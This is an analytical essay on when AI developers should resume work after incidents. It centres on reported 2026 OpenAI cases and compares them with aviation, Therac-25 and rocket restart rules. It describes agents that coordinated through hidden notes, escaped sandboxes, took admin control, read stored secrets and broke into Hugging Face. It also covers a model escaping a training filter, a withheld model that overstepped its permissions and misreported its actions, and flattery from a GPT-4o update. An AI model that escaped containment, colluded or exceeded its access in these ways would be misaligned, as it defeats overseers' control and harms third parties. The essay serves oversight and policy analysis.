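In July, August and October 2026, OpenAI restarted work that it had stopped after an incident. Each time, it relied mainly on stronger barriers around its models. After the July restart, agents were back on the internet within about a day and inside Hugging Face's systems within four days. After the August restart, a much less harmful escape followed in September. The October restart depended on cutting frontier training off from the internet entirely. These pauses affected testing, training or use inside the company. The clearest case of a pause that affected customers is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which went better because the company could return to an earlier version.

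| Date (2026) | Decision | What OpenAI had changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let a security test continue after an alert | Nothing | Agents kept control of an internal service until it failed on 4 July |
| 7 July | Restart security tests | Repaired one flaw, removed a shared credential, blocked some requests | Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| By 18 August | Restart reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | A research model reached the internet on 20 September |
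| 1 October | Restart reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Barred internet access during frontier training | Outside investigators reported new weaknesses on 22 October |

### An alert that stopped nothing

The trouble began during training in May, when some agents had tasks that needed files from the internet, which they were not allowed to access. On 12 May one of them asked any other agent for a missing file by leaving a note in a shared software store, an internal service from which sandboxed agents could install programs. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were using the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

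On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The report doesn't give their reasons, but one may have been that an attack during a hacking exercise can look like the test working as planned. Knowing where the activity came from may have made the alert seem less serious to the staff. But agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted, tracing a serious alert to a test would not be enough to keep the test running, because the alert would still be accurate.

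### The July repair

The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the store late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that agents had controlled the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt store online by 01:16 UTC, less than five and a half hours later. They removed a credential shared by many research jobs, blocked the flawed part of the software and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. They also reported the flaw to the store's maker, JFrog.

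At midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. This was some evidence that the repair worked, but also a sign that agents were still trying to get out. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began that day.

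When OpenAI restarted the tests, it knew how the agents had gained control of the store, and it had fixed that flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or see how much it mattered. But one team had noticed it in May, and the 27 June responders had also seen it. The post says that early signals "should" have led to an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could" have.

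The repair also didn't change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had both the message board and the internet. Rebuilding the store wiped the notes, but the model could still have learned from that period that looking for such things was worthwhile.

On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, eventually on 41 of them. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and downloaded private code. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

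### Shutting down in stages

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of the store's credentials. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A 30-minute limit starting at the alert would have stopped the agents before they read the secrets.

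Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test that day, another internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. Withdrawing only the model behind the first attack would have left that material available to the next model.

OpenAI then widened the pause. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely and at first denied outbound network access to all work in its research sandboxes. It also cut the sandboxes off from the software store, which it later removed. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work on the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. Four days later it found another version from the family still in use and shut that down too. A pause is hard to carry out if the developer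 lacks a complete list of where its models are running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests by model or type of task.

Restarting was also gradual. OpenAI had paused all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether to resume each kind of work, giving priority to safety research. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release was over by 18 August, eight days before OpenAI and METR published their explanations of the break-in.

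By late August OpenAI was applying different tests for restarting different work. Ordinary research could restart once it met the new security requirements. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run had to wait until smaller runs provided more evidence that models behaved well. The research model that drove the attack remained locked away. OpenAI was therefore stricter where it had more reason to doubt the model itself, although it did not describe its decisions that way.

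Astra was under a separate restriction because of its hacking ability. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, though the model that reused the old key material on 19 July came from the same family. The two models had different post-training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, so a fault in one is a reason to examine the other but doesn't prove that the other has it.

Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) welcomed the pauses and new controls, though some thought they did not go far enough. Fortune also described a similar tool at Anthropic that blocks anything resembling an escape from a test, ends the task and then alerts a person. Under OpenAI's rule, the people alerted decided whether to stop, at least until the company's automatic shutdown was ready.

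### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep its training environment offline, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

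Detection was much faster than in July, when agents were on the internet for more than 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The time taken to stop the model had not improved as much. It took two and a half hours, five times the 30-minute limit, even though a person knew about the alert almost at once. The model did little harm this time, but in July some agents had read hundreds of passwords and keys within three hours of an alert.

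OpenAI announced a new pause on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites during the summer. In one case, the agents had found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere. The new pause covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. It was broader than the August pause in reinforcement learning, although the incident was much smaller.

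The two incidents need different fixes. Better isolation would address a model escaping an offline training environment, but not an agent misusing internet access it was given. TechSpot says OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape, which is consistent with the conditions for restarting, since they were mostly about containment. OpenAI said it would validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing before restarting. Condon quotes a looser condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider could check whether OpenAI had done the testing, but not whether it was confident.

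Neither version required OpenAI to find out why the model had tried to get out. But the company also decided to abandon that model, without first proving that it was at fault, and to start a fresh run with improved alignment training. That is reasonable when nobody can tell what the training has instilled, and the developer loses only the work already put into the run. However, a new run with the same tasks and rewards could produce the same habit, so its safety depends on whether the alignment improvements address the real cause.

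### The October restart

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. The date appears in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. OpenAI published its main account of the new safeguards later, on 23 October.

OpenAI's main change was to remove internet access from frontier training instead of filtering it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports the ban. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an "offline world" for its models and had its strongest models attack the barriers. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

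These results are useful because OpenAI can fix a vulnerability only after somebody finds it, but they are also a reason to expect more vulnerabilities. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems. A resumption test that relies on adversarial testing should therefore cover both the number of vulnerabilities found and fixed and whether testers with plenty of time and computing power have stopped finding new ones.

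Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September escape to a configuration error that the model used. The error was outside the model, so OpenAI could correct it without studying the model. This explanation is accurate but seems incomplete, because OpenAI would have had little reason to abandon the training run if the error had been the only cause.

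Three days before the October restart, OpenAI had proposed a stricter standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and the paper's guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework, so the restart probably did not meet that standard. Under such a rule, a developer would at least have to write down what it had learned from an incident before continuing the run.

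### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

During the same pause, OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers had expected in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, identifies two evaluations on which it did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

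Customers want agents that can use websites, email and company systems, so OpenAI can't protect them by keeping the model offline, as it can during training. It has to rely much more on how the model behaves. That may be why the company could restart training after improving the barriers and still refuse to release this model.

OpenAI did not need to know why GPT-6.1 Astra had become more deceptive in order to withhold it, because the model did worse than its predecessor on the same tests. This kind of comparison is quick and hard to dispute, but it only screens out models that are worse than the last one. If the predecessor is already too deceptive, an equally deceptive successor can pass.

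Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection also applies to the restarts, because OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when the evidence was good enough, both when it held a model back and when it resumed work.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published that month, describes sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding further protections on release. A replacement model can pass through all these steps without anyone explaining why the earlier model failed. Its test results are much stronger evidence of a fix if OpenAI did not train it on the tests that the earlier model failed.

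### Would an explanation have prevented the July breach?

A rule against restarting until the cause was explained would have kept ExploitGym off after 5 July. OpenAI took from 20 July to 26 August to publish its explanation of the later break-in, so even a much faster inquiry would probably have continued past 13 July. That delay would have prevented the attack on those dates, but agents could have done the same thing after a later restart. The better argument for the rule is what investigators would have learned.

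OpenAI had preserved the old store's contents, including the agents' notes. Anyone asking why agents had taken over a software store would have had good reason to read those notes, and would have learned that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for about six weeks. It's hard to believe that OpenAI would then have restarted the tests after repairing only one service. It might also have applied protections it already had, such as the instructions and harness from its coding product, and extended its monitoring to the tests. Its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, enough time to stop the run even with a delay of two and a half hours, as in September.

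The rule could easily have failed, though. By 6 July OpenAI knew that a flaw in another company's software had let agents become administrators. If the rule had accepted that explanation, the tests could have restarted the same day they did. The pause might also have been too narrow. In late May agents had reached the internet from training runs as well, and in one unrelated piece of research they had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A pause limited to security tests would have let that kind of work continue.

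The case for isolation is simpler, because the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without an outside connection, whatever they wanted. On 20 July OpenAI cut off its research sandboxes within about a day of the alert, long before it understood the agents' motives. If it had done the same on 5 July, the agents would have needed an entirely different way out. Requiring isolation also covers motives that nobody has thought of, and no one can meet the requirement just by offering a convenient explanation.

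OpenAI thought it had strengthened isolation on 6 July. It had tested the sandbox before the incident, and agents got around it through flaws nobody knew about. It strengthened its research environments again in August, and a model got out in September. In each case, some path to the outside remained, guarded by a filter or a shared service. Removing the connection is a much stronger measure, but it makes some work impossible because agents often need to install software or look things up. It also would not have fully protected OpenAI's own systems, which the agents attacked from inside.

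Considering only the attack on Hugging Face, full disconnection was the surer remedy, and the kind of repair OpenAI made was not enough. But on 5 July the choice was between repairing one service and disconnecting everything, and disconnection would have looked excessive to anyone who thought the problem was a single software flaw. It would have looked reasonable to someone who knew what the agents had been doing and for how long. OpenAI already had this information, and gathering it might have taken days. The company did not need to find the behaviour's origin in training first.

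Explaining the July incident did not prevent another in September. OpenAI had published a long account of it that identified contributing causes in its tests, training and safeguards. Less than four weeks after that account came out, another research model escaped through a gap in a filter. The harm was far smaller this time, and some of the remedies, such as new kinds of alignment training, take time to reach models.

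### When a developer can go back

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April, which reduced the problem, and began a rollback to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours, and people could keep using ChatGPT throughout.

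OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, but its explanation was still tentative. It suspected several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other tests looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among those it used to decide whether to launch.

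OpenAI did not need an explanation of the fault to restore the old model. When an update introduces a fault, going back to the previous version usually removes it, whichever change was responsible. Hundreds of millions of people had also used the old version for weeks, which gave better evidence of how it behaved in ordinary conversation than a few days of testing could give about a new fix. OpenAI did need an explanation for the next update, because otherwise it might have made the same combination of changes again.

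OpenAI could not have used this kind of rollback in July 2026. It was running the research model to measure that model's abilities, and testing an older model would not have measured them. There was also no obviously safe version to return to, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack too. The research model had probed its environment more often as training went on, so an earlier saved copy might have done so less, but the behaviour had no clear starting point.

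In July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store in a clean state, which was a rollback of sorts. The rebuild removed the agents' accounts and messages, but it could not change the model, and it left other flaws in the store for the agents to find.

Rollback is also much less useful once the harm has left the developer's control. Returning to an older model does not recover stolen passwords or private code, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot make everyone else stop using them. Even in customer service, the older version may lack safeguards that the developer has added since, or may no longer work with tools that customers depend on. To be able to roll back, a developer has to keep the old model, its instructions and its surrounding software working, and check from time to time that it can still switch back.

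Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra had much the same effect as a rollback, because customers stayed on the version they had, but it exposed no one to the new model first. OpenAI faced a harder choice with the September training run. It could have gone back to a copy of the model saved before 20 September, but the tendency behind the escape might have been there for weeks before the model acted on it. Starting again meant that OpenAI did not have to guess which copy was safe.

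## What do other industries require before restarting?

Regulators in other industries often let a machine return to service before anyone knows why it failed. In the five cases below, restarting went badly when the maker had fixed a cause it had only guessed, and better when the maker had limited the harm any failure could do. Five famous cases can't prove a rule, because a correct guess seldom leads to a public inquiry.

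| Case | What people knew at the restart | What had changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet airliner, March 1954 | No established cause | Dozens of possible weak points | Another Comet broke up 16 days later |
| Therac-25 radiation machine, autumn 1985 | A suspected switch fault | The switch and related software | Four more patients received overdoses |
| Boeing 787, April 2013 | A battery cell had short-circuited, for unknown reasons | Redesigned battery in a steel enclosure | Cells failed again, without a fire in the aircraft |
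| Starship rocket, early 2025 | Investigation still open | Repairs that SpaceX had identified | The next rocket also exploded |
| Boeing 737 MAX, November 2020 | A detailed account of the cause | Flight-control software and pilot training | No further crash of that kind |

### Fixing every cause that people could imagine

On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet passenger services at once, but the British government left the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness in force.

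The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how the Comet returned to service. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft, listed whatever might have destroyed the plane, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, cracks in the wing, weak window panels and an engine fire. Engineers then made changes to guard against these. They also put steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke, though no blade ever had. The board's chairman wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". When the committee finished, it still thought fire was the most likely cause.

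A separate advisory body, the Air Safety Board, admitted that nobody had found the cause. It could not rule out a link with a Comet that had crashed in a storm near Calcutta the year before. It still recommended a return to normal service, because everyone had done all that was humanly possible. That was true, but it gave the minister little evidence about whether the aircraft was safe.

Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, at about the same height and time after leaving Rome as the first. All 21 people on board died.

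The cause was metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loads, in the pressurized cabin. The committee had worried about fatigue in the wing but thought it much less likely in the cabin. After the second crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, real and simulated combined. The two aircraft that crashed had made 1,290 and 900 flights.

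De Havilland had trusted the cabin because a test section survived 18,000 pressurizations in 1953. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its working pressure, which slightly stretched the metal where the stress was greatest and probably made the section last longer than a cabin in service. The earlier test therefore made the later one less informative. A developer has a similar problem if it trains a model on examples that resemble its safety tests and then relies on the test results.

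A short wait would have brought in more evidence. When flights resumed, the navy was still raising wreckage, and the front of the cabin did not reach the laboratory until 15 April. But the wreckage alone did not lead investigators to the cabin. They began to suspect it mainly because the two accidents were so alike and because the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other explanations. The failed modifications helped them find the cause, but only after a second aircraft was lost. Under a stop-until-explained rule, the Comet would have stayed grounded at least until the summer, and the rule would have worked only if somebody had thought of testing a whole cabin.

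The original Comet did not return to airline service even after investigators found the cause of its crashes. In February 1955, the British government told Parliament that returning it to service would require extensive and costly modifications, according to Hansard (1955), the official record of debates.

Much the same happened in software with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, is the standard account. In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a patient a massive overdose while its display showed no dose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch that reported the position of a turntable, which had to put the right equipment between the beam and the patient. AECL changed the switch arrangement and the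 software that read it, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

Four more patients received overdoses by January 1987, and three of them died. After one of these accidents, in March 1986, a hospital in Tyler, Texas, took its machine out of use. AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault, an outside firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital restarted the machine on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

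The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found the trigger themselves. If an experienced operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, the screen showed the new settings but the machine was not properly set up for them. Engineers who typed more slowly would not have seen the fault.

Finding the editing error in the Tyler machine did not prevent the overdose of January 1987, which came from a different software error. Regulators in the United States and Canada then recommended taking every Therac-25 out of routine use until AECL had made broader changes, including adding a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam without relying on the software. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing error, but its hardware interlocks blew fuses and kept the beam from harming anyone.

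### Containing a failure that nobody could explain

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. On 16 January, another failed during an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded American 787s that day, and other countries grounded theirs. Boeing assumed that the 787's batteries would fail again.

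The FAA's grounding order included a resume-after-fix rule from the first day. Before flying again, operators had to modify the battery system, or take other action, using a method the FAA approved. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included no such condition.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate aircraft, traced the Boston fire to a short circuit in one of two neighbouring cells. The cell overheated and set off the others. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) explains that the heat had damaged the cells too badly for investigators to tell what caused the short circuit, and later laboratory tests did not settle it. The investigators found several possible causes, including wrinkles in the cells' windings, metal debris from welding, and joints that overheated under heavy current.

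Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had estimated that a cell would overheat and release gas about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in fewer than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right and the failures independent, the chance of two so soon would have been less than one in 70,000. Boeing had relied on the record of about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed, and on a single test of an early version of the battery, in which engineers drove a nail through one cell and the overheating did not spread. Neither result came from the battery that Boeing installed, operating as it would in an aircraft.

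The redesign had three layers. Boeing improved the manufacture and charging of the cells to make a failure less likely. It added insulation between them to make a failure less likely to spread. It also put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas out of the aircraft. The first two layers depended partly on theories about the cause, but the third did not. The FAA's order allowing the modified aircraft to return took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding and 19 months before the NTSB's report came out.

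Cells still failed after the redesign. In January 2014 one of the eight cells in a redesigned battery overheated in a Japan Airlines 787 on the ground at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the gas vented outside the plane as intended. In November 2017 a battery overheated in a United Airlines 787 approaching Paris, which landed safely. The 787's first fatal crash, in Ahmedabad in June 2025, seems to have been unrelated to the batteries. According to India's preliminary report, the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cut-off position just after take-off.

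In July 2013, a fire badly damaged an Ethiopian Airlines 787 parked at Heathrow. British investigators traced it to a different lithium battery, in the emergency locator transmitter, where trapped wires had probably caused a short circuit. Boeing's enclosure did not protect against this fire because it covered only the two batteries that were known to be dangerous.

### Rockets that may fail again

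The United States treats why a commercial rocket failed and whether it may fly again as separate questions. After what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a mishap, the company usually has to investigate under the agency's supervision. According to an FAA fact sheet, flights can resume once the FAA accepts the final report, which closes the investigation, or once it makes a "return to flight determination" while the investigation is still open.

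A rocket may return to flight once the FAA has determined that nothing involved in the mishap affects public safety. A rocket could therefore fly again after an unexplained engine failure, provided that another failure would destroy only the rocket and its cargo. According to Flying's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight*, a return while the investigation is still open has to meet three requirements, including that the mishap itself did not jeopardize public safety.

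The second route can be very quick. SpaceX's Falcon 9 failed in flight on 11 July 2024, and the FAA cleared it to fly again two weeks later, while the investigation was still open (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Falcon 9 Rocket Cleared for Return to Space, FAA says*, 2024). In August, a Falcon 9 booster failed to land safely, and the rocket flew again three days later (Wall, *FAA clears SpaceX to resume Falcon 9 rocket launches*).

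The FAA used the same route for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, after one exploded over the Caribbean in January 2025. Revill's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January 'Mishap' Investigations* reports that SpaceX had identified 11 corrective actions, and that the FAA had verified that SpaceX would carry them out before the next flight. That flight, on 6 March, also ended in an explosion, in a similar phase of flight. SpaceX later attributed the two explosions to different faults. The FAA's decision did not ensure that Starship was repaired, but it may have adequately protected the public, since nobody was hurt.

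For rocket launches, the answer depends on how close the debris came to people. ProPublica reported that the pilot of an aircraft carrying 283 people was short of fuel, declared an emergency and flew through the area marked out for falling debris to land. The world's largest pilots' union has questioned whether the FAA has a suitable process for handling rocket mishaps. The FAA told ProPublica that a catastrophe is extremely improbable because it limits the number of aircraft exposed.

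Outsiders can't easily check that answer. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) reports that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track the wreckage of one Starship, and that the FAA refused to release information showing where debris fell. In November 2026 the FAA proposed changing how companies must show they have protected against accidents with several casualties, according to *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026).

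Every return to flight that the FAA (2026) announced between February and July 2026 followed a closed investigation. Falcon 9 returned after four days, Blue Origin's New Glenn after 33 and Starship after 52. Investigators traced the New Glenn mishap to a leak of very cold fluid that froze a hydraulic line. For Falcon 9, the FAA's statement gives the probable root cause as the engine's failure to ignite, which does little more than describe the mishap, though the full report may go deeper. Still, a rule that demands a root cause can be satisfied in four days if the regulator accepts a shallow one. This matters less for rockets because the FAA also asks whether the public is safe.

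### Stopping before anyone had linked two crashes

In March 2019 regulators disagreed about whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were nearly new and crashed within minutes of take-off.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March. That evening the FAA said that its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after better satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had behaved alike.

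China had acted on a pattern, much as a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall far enough, whatever the reason. The FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. That took only two more days, and no third aircraft crashed in that time. But the evidence came quickly because satellites had tracked the flight and the wreckage was on land. If the aircraft had crashed into deep water, the same standard of proof could have kept the 737 MAX flying for weeks.

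The more serious delay came after the first crash, when regulators already knew a good deal about the cause. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated in December that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A US House committee published that estimate a year later.

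The FAA had a largely correct explanation of the first crash, which made it more comfortable about not grounding the aircraft. The danger seemed manageable until Boeing replaced the software, as long as pilots knew what the software might do. The second crew knew about the procedure and still could not save their plane.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. By the time it cleared the plane in November 2020, investigators had explained both crashes in detail, Boeing had changed the MCAS flight-control software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. European regulators finished their own review in January 2021. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a rule of stopping until the cause is explained that worked, although the regulators also required a tested repair.

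The FAA has since acted faster on less evidence. On 8 November 2025, days after an MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed in Louisville, it barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs. A week later it extended the order to the MD-10 and DC-10 because an analysis showed they shared key design features with the MD-11. The NTSB was still investigating the crash when the FAA issued both orders.

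### What carries over to AI

The Comet investigators had to recover a broken aircraft from the seabed and then experiment on a different one. The inquiry heard that, among cabins built to the same drawings, the longest-lasting could be expected to survive at least nine times as many flights as the weakest. A single test was therefore a poor guide to how long another Comet would last. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, have identical weights, so testers can run the same model that failed, thousands of times if necessary, and what they learn about those weights applies to every copy.

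An agent's log is also a far better record than the staff in Tyler had, which was an operator's memory of what she had typed. These advantages disappear if nobody is allowed to run the model, as METR found when OpenAI blocked access to the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But the developer can reverse that decision, whereas the heat damage to a 787's battery can't be undone.

Identical copies are more dangerous in service, however. Because Comet cabins varied, the weakest failed first, and BOAC could ground the others before they failed too. A model may have no weaker copy that fails before the rest. Many copies could fail on the same day if they all encountered the same trigger, such as hidden instructions on a popular website. The case for pausing at the first serious sign of trouble is therefore stronger for a widely used model than for an aircraft.

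A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw or correct every copy at once, whereas Boeing's engineers had to modify each 787. The order covering the DC-10 is also a precedent for related AI models. If two models share most of their training and one fails, a regulator could reasonably require tests of both without first proving that they share the fault.

The comparison is weaker for testing. The engineers at Farnborough could simulate most of a cabin's working life by raising and lowering the pressure, because they knew which loads mattered. Boeing could deliberately overheat a battery cell and check whether the enclosure held. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions to test for an AI model, whose behaviour can change with the wording of a request, the tools it has, messages from other agents or signs that it is being tested. The Therac-25 is a better guide, since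 its fault appeared only when an operator typed a particular sequence quickly. But its software did not detect tests and behave differently during them, as an AI model can.

Boeing's steel box for the 787's battery has to withstand a known amount of heat and pressure, but an AI sandbox has to contain a model that may spend an hour trying different ways out. The AI measures most like Boeing's box are those that leave the model nothing to get around, such as a training environment with no internet connection.

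AI also lacks a settled engineering theory of how trained models fail. Once the tank test had pointed to fatigue, engineers could measure the stress beside a window, compare it with the known strength of the alloy, and work out what a safer cabin would need. They also knew from the theory to check around every opening in the cabin. If investigators established that a model had learned from faulty training tasks to remove obstacles, they could not yet calculate which other obstacles it would remove, or how much retraining would be enough. An explanation is therefore less useful in AI, and a developer would have to support it with many more tests.

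This difference may shrink. De Havilland did not have a settled theory of fatigue in pressurized cabins either. The inquiry found that nobody realized such cabins needed special precautions against fatigue until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. AI developers today are in much the same position, building something beyond earlier experience and relying on tests whose weaknesses they don't fully know. They are less like modern airlines, which have decades of accident reports to draw on.

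The right restart test for AI depends on the activity. The rocket test fits training and security testing, where the developer can try to keep the public out of reach, as the FAA does by closing areas of sea and sky. A developer would have to show that the same failure could not affect anyone outside if it happened again. OpenAI's restart of October 2026, with frontier training cut off from the internet, was a reasonable attempt to meet this standard. Its restart of 7 July would have failed, because agents had been reaching the internet for weeks. Nobody can draw a hazard area around a model that has found a way online, the way the FAA can for a rocket by calculating where debris will fall.

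Customer service has no equivalent of an empty sea, where a failure would harm no one. The 787 is the better model for it, provided that the developer can identify the worst harm and block it directly. In the invented case of the deleted backups, that would mean keeping a second set that no agent has permission to delete. This set would survive whether the fault lay in the access token, the phrase "old copies" or the model's habits. Narrowing the token, rewording the instruction and retraining the model would also be worth doing, but a developer that did only those things would be relying on a list of fixes for suspected causes, as the Comet's return to service did.

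## Who gains when an incident is blamed on something other than the model?

If the pause is shorter when the model is not at fault, the developer has a financial reason to blame something else. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to stop serving customers for six weeks after a model fault, but for only one week after an environment fault, such as a misconfigured network or an overly broad access token. If each week costs the developer $10 million, blaming the environment saves it $50 million, whether or not the environment was at fault.

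### How large a fine would deter a false finding?

Let G be the $50 million saving, q the chance that somebody exposes a false finding, and F the fine for making one. A developer that cared only about money would tell the truth if the fine it could expect to pay were larger than the saving. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, and amounts in millions of dollars:

$$qF > G \quad\Rightarrow\quad F > \frac{G}{q} = \frac{50}{0.2} = 250$$

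The regulator could also make any developer it catches serve the other five weeks. The developer would then keep the saving only if it wasn't caught, so the condition becomes qF > (1 − q)G, and the fine has to exceed $200 million.

| Chance of exposure | Fine needed if the developer keeps the saving | Fine needed if it must also serve the missed weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $250 million | $200 million |
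| 1 in 2 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 4 in 5 | $62.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Certain | $50 million | None |

State penalties are far below these amounts. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the chance of exposure is one in five, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000. The developer in the example would lose that much in under three and a half hours of downtime.

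Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The grounds for a fine include giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. A blog post about an incident is not such an answer, so the Commission would first have to request information formally.

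Fines are only part of the deterrent. Employees may talk, customers may leave, and a company selling shares can get into trouble for misleading investors. California's whistleblower protection may deter companies more than its fine does, because it makes exposure more likely.

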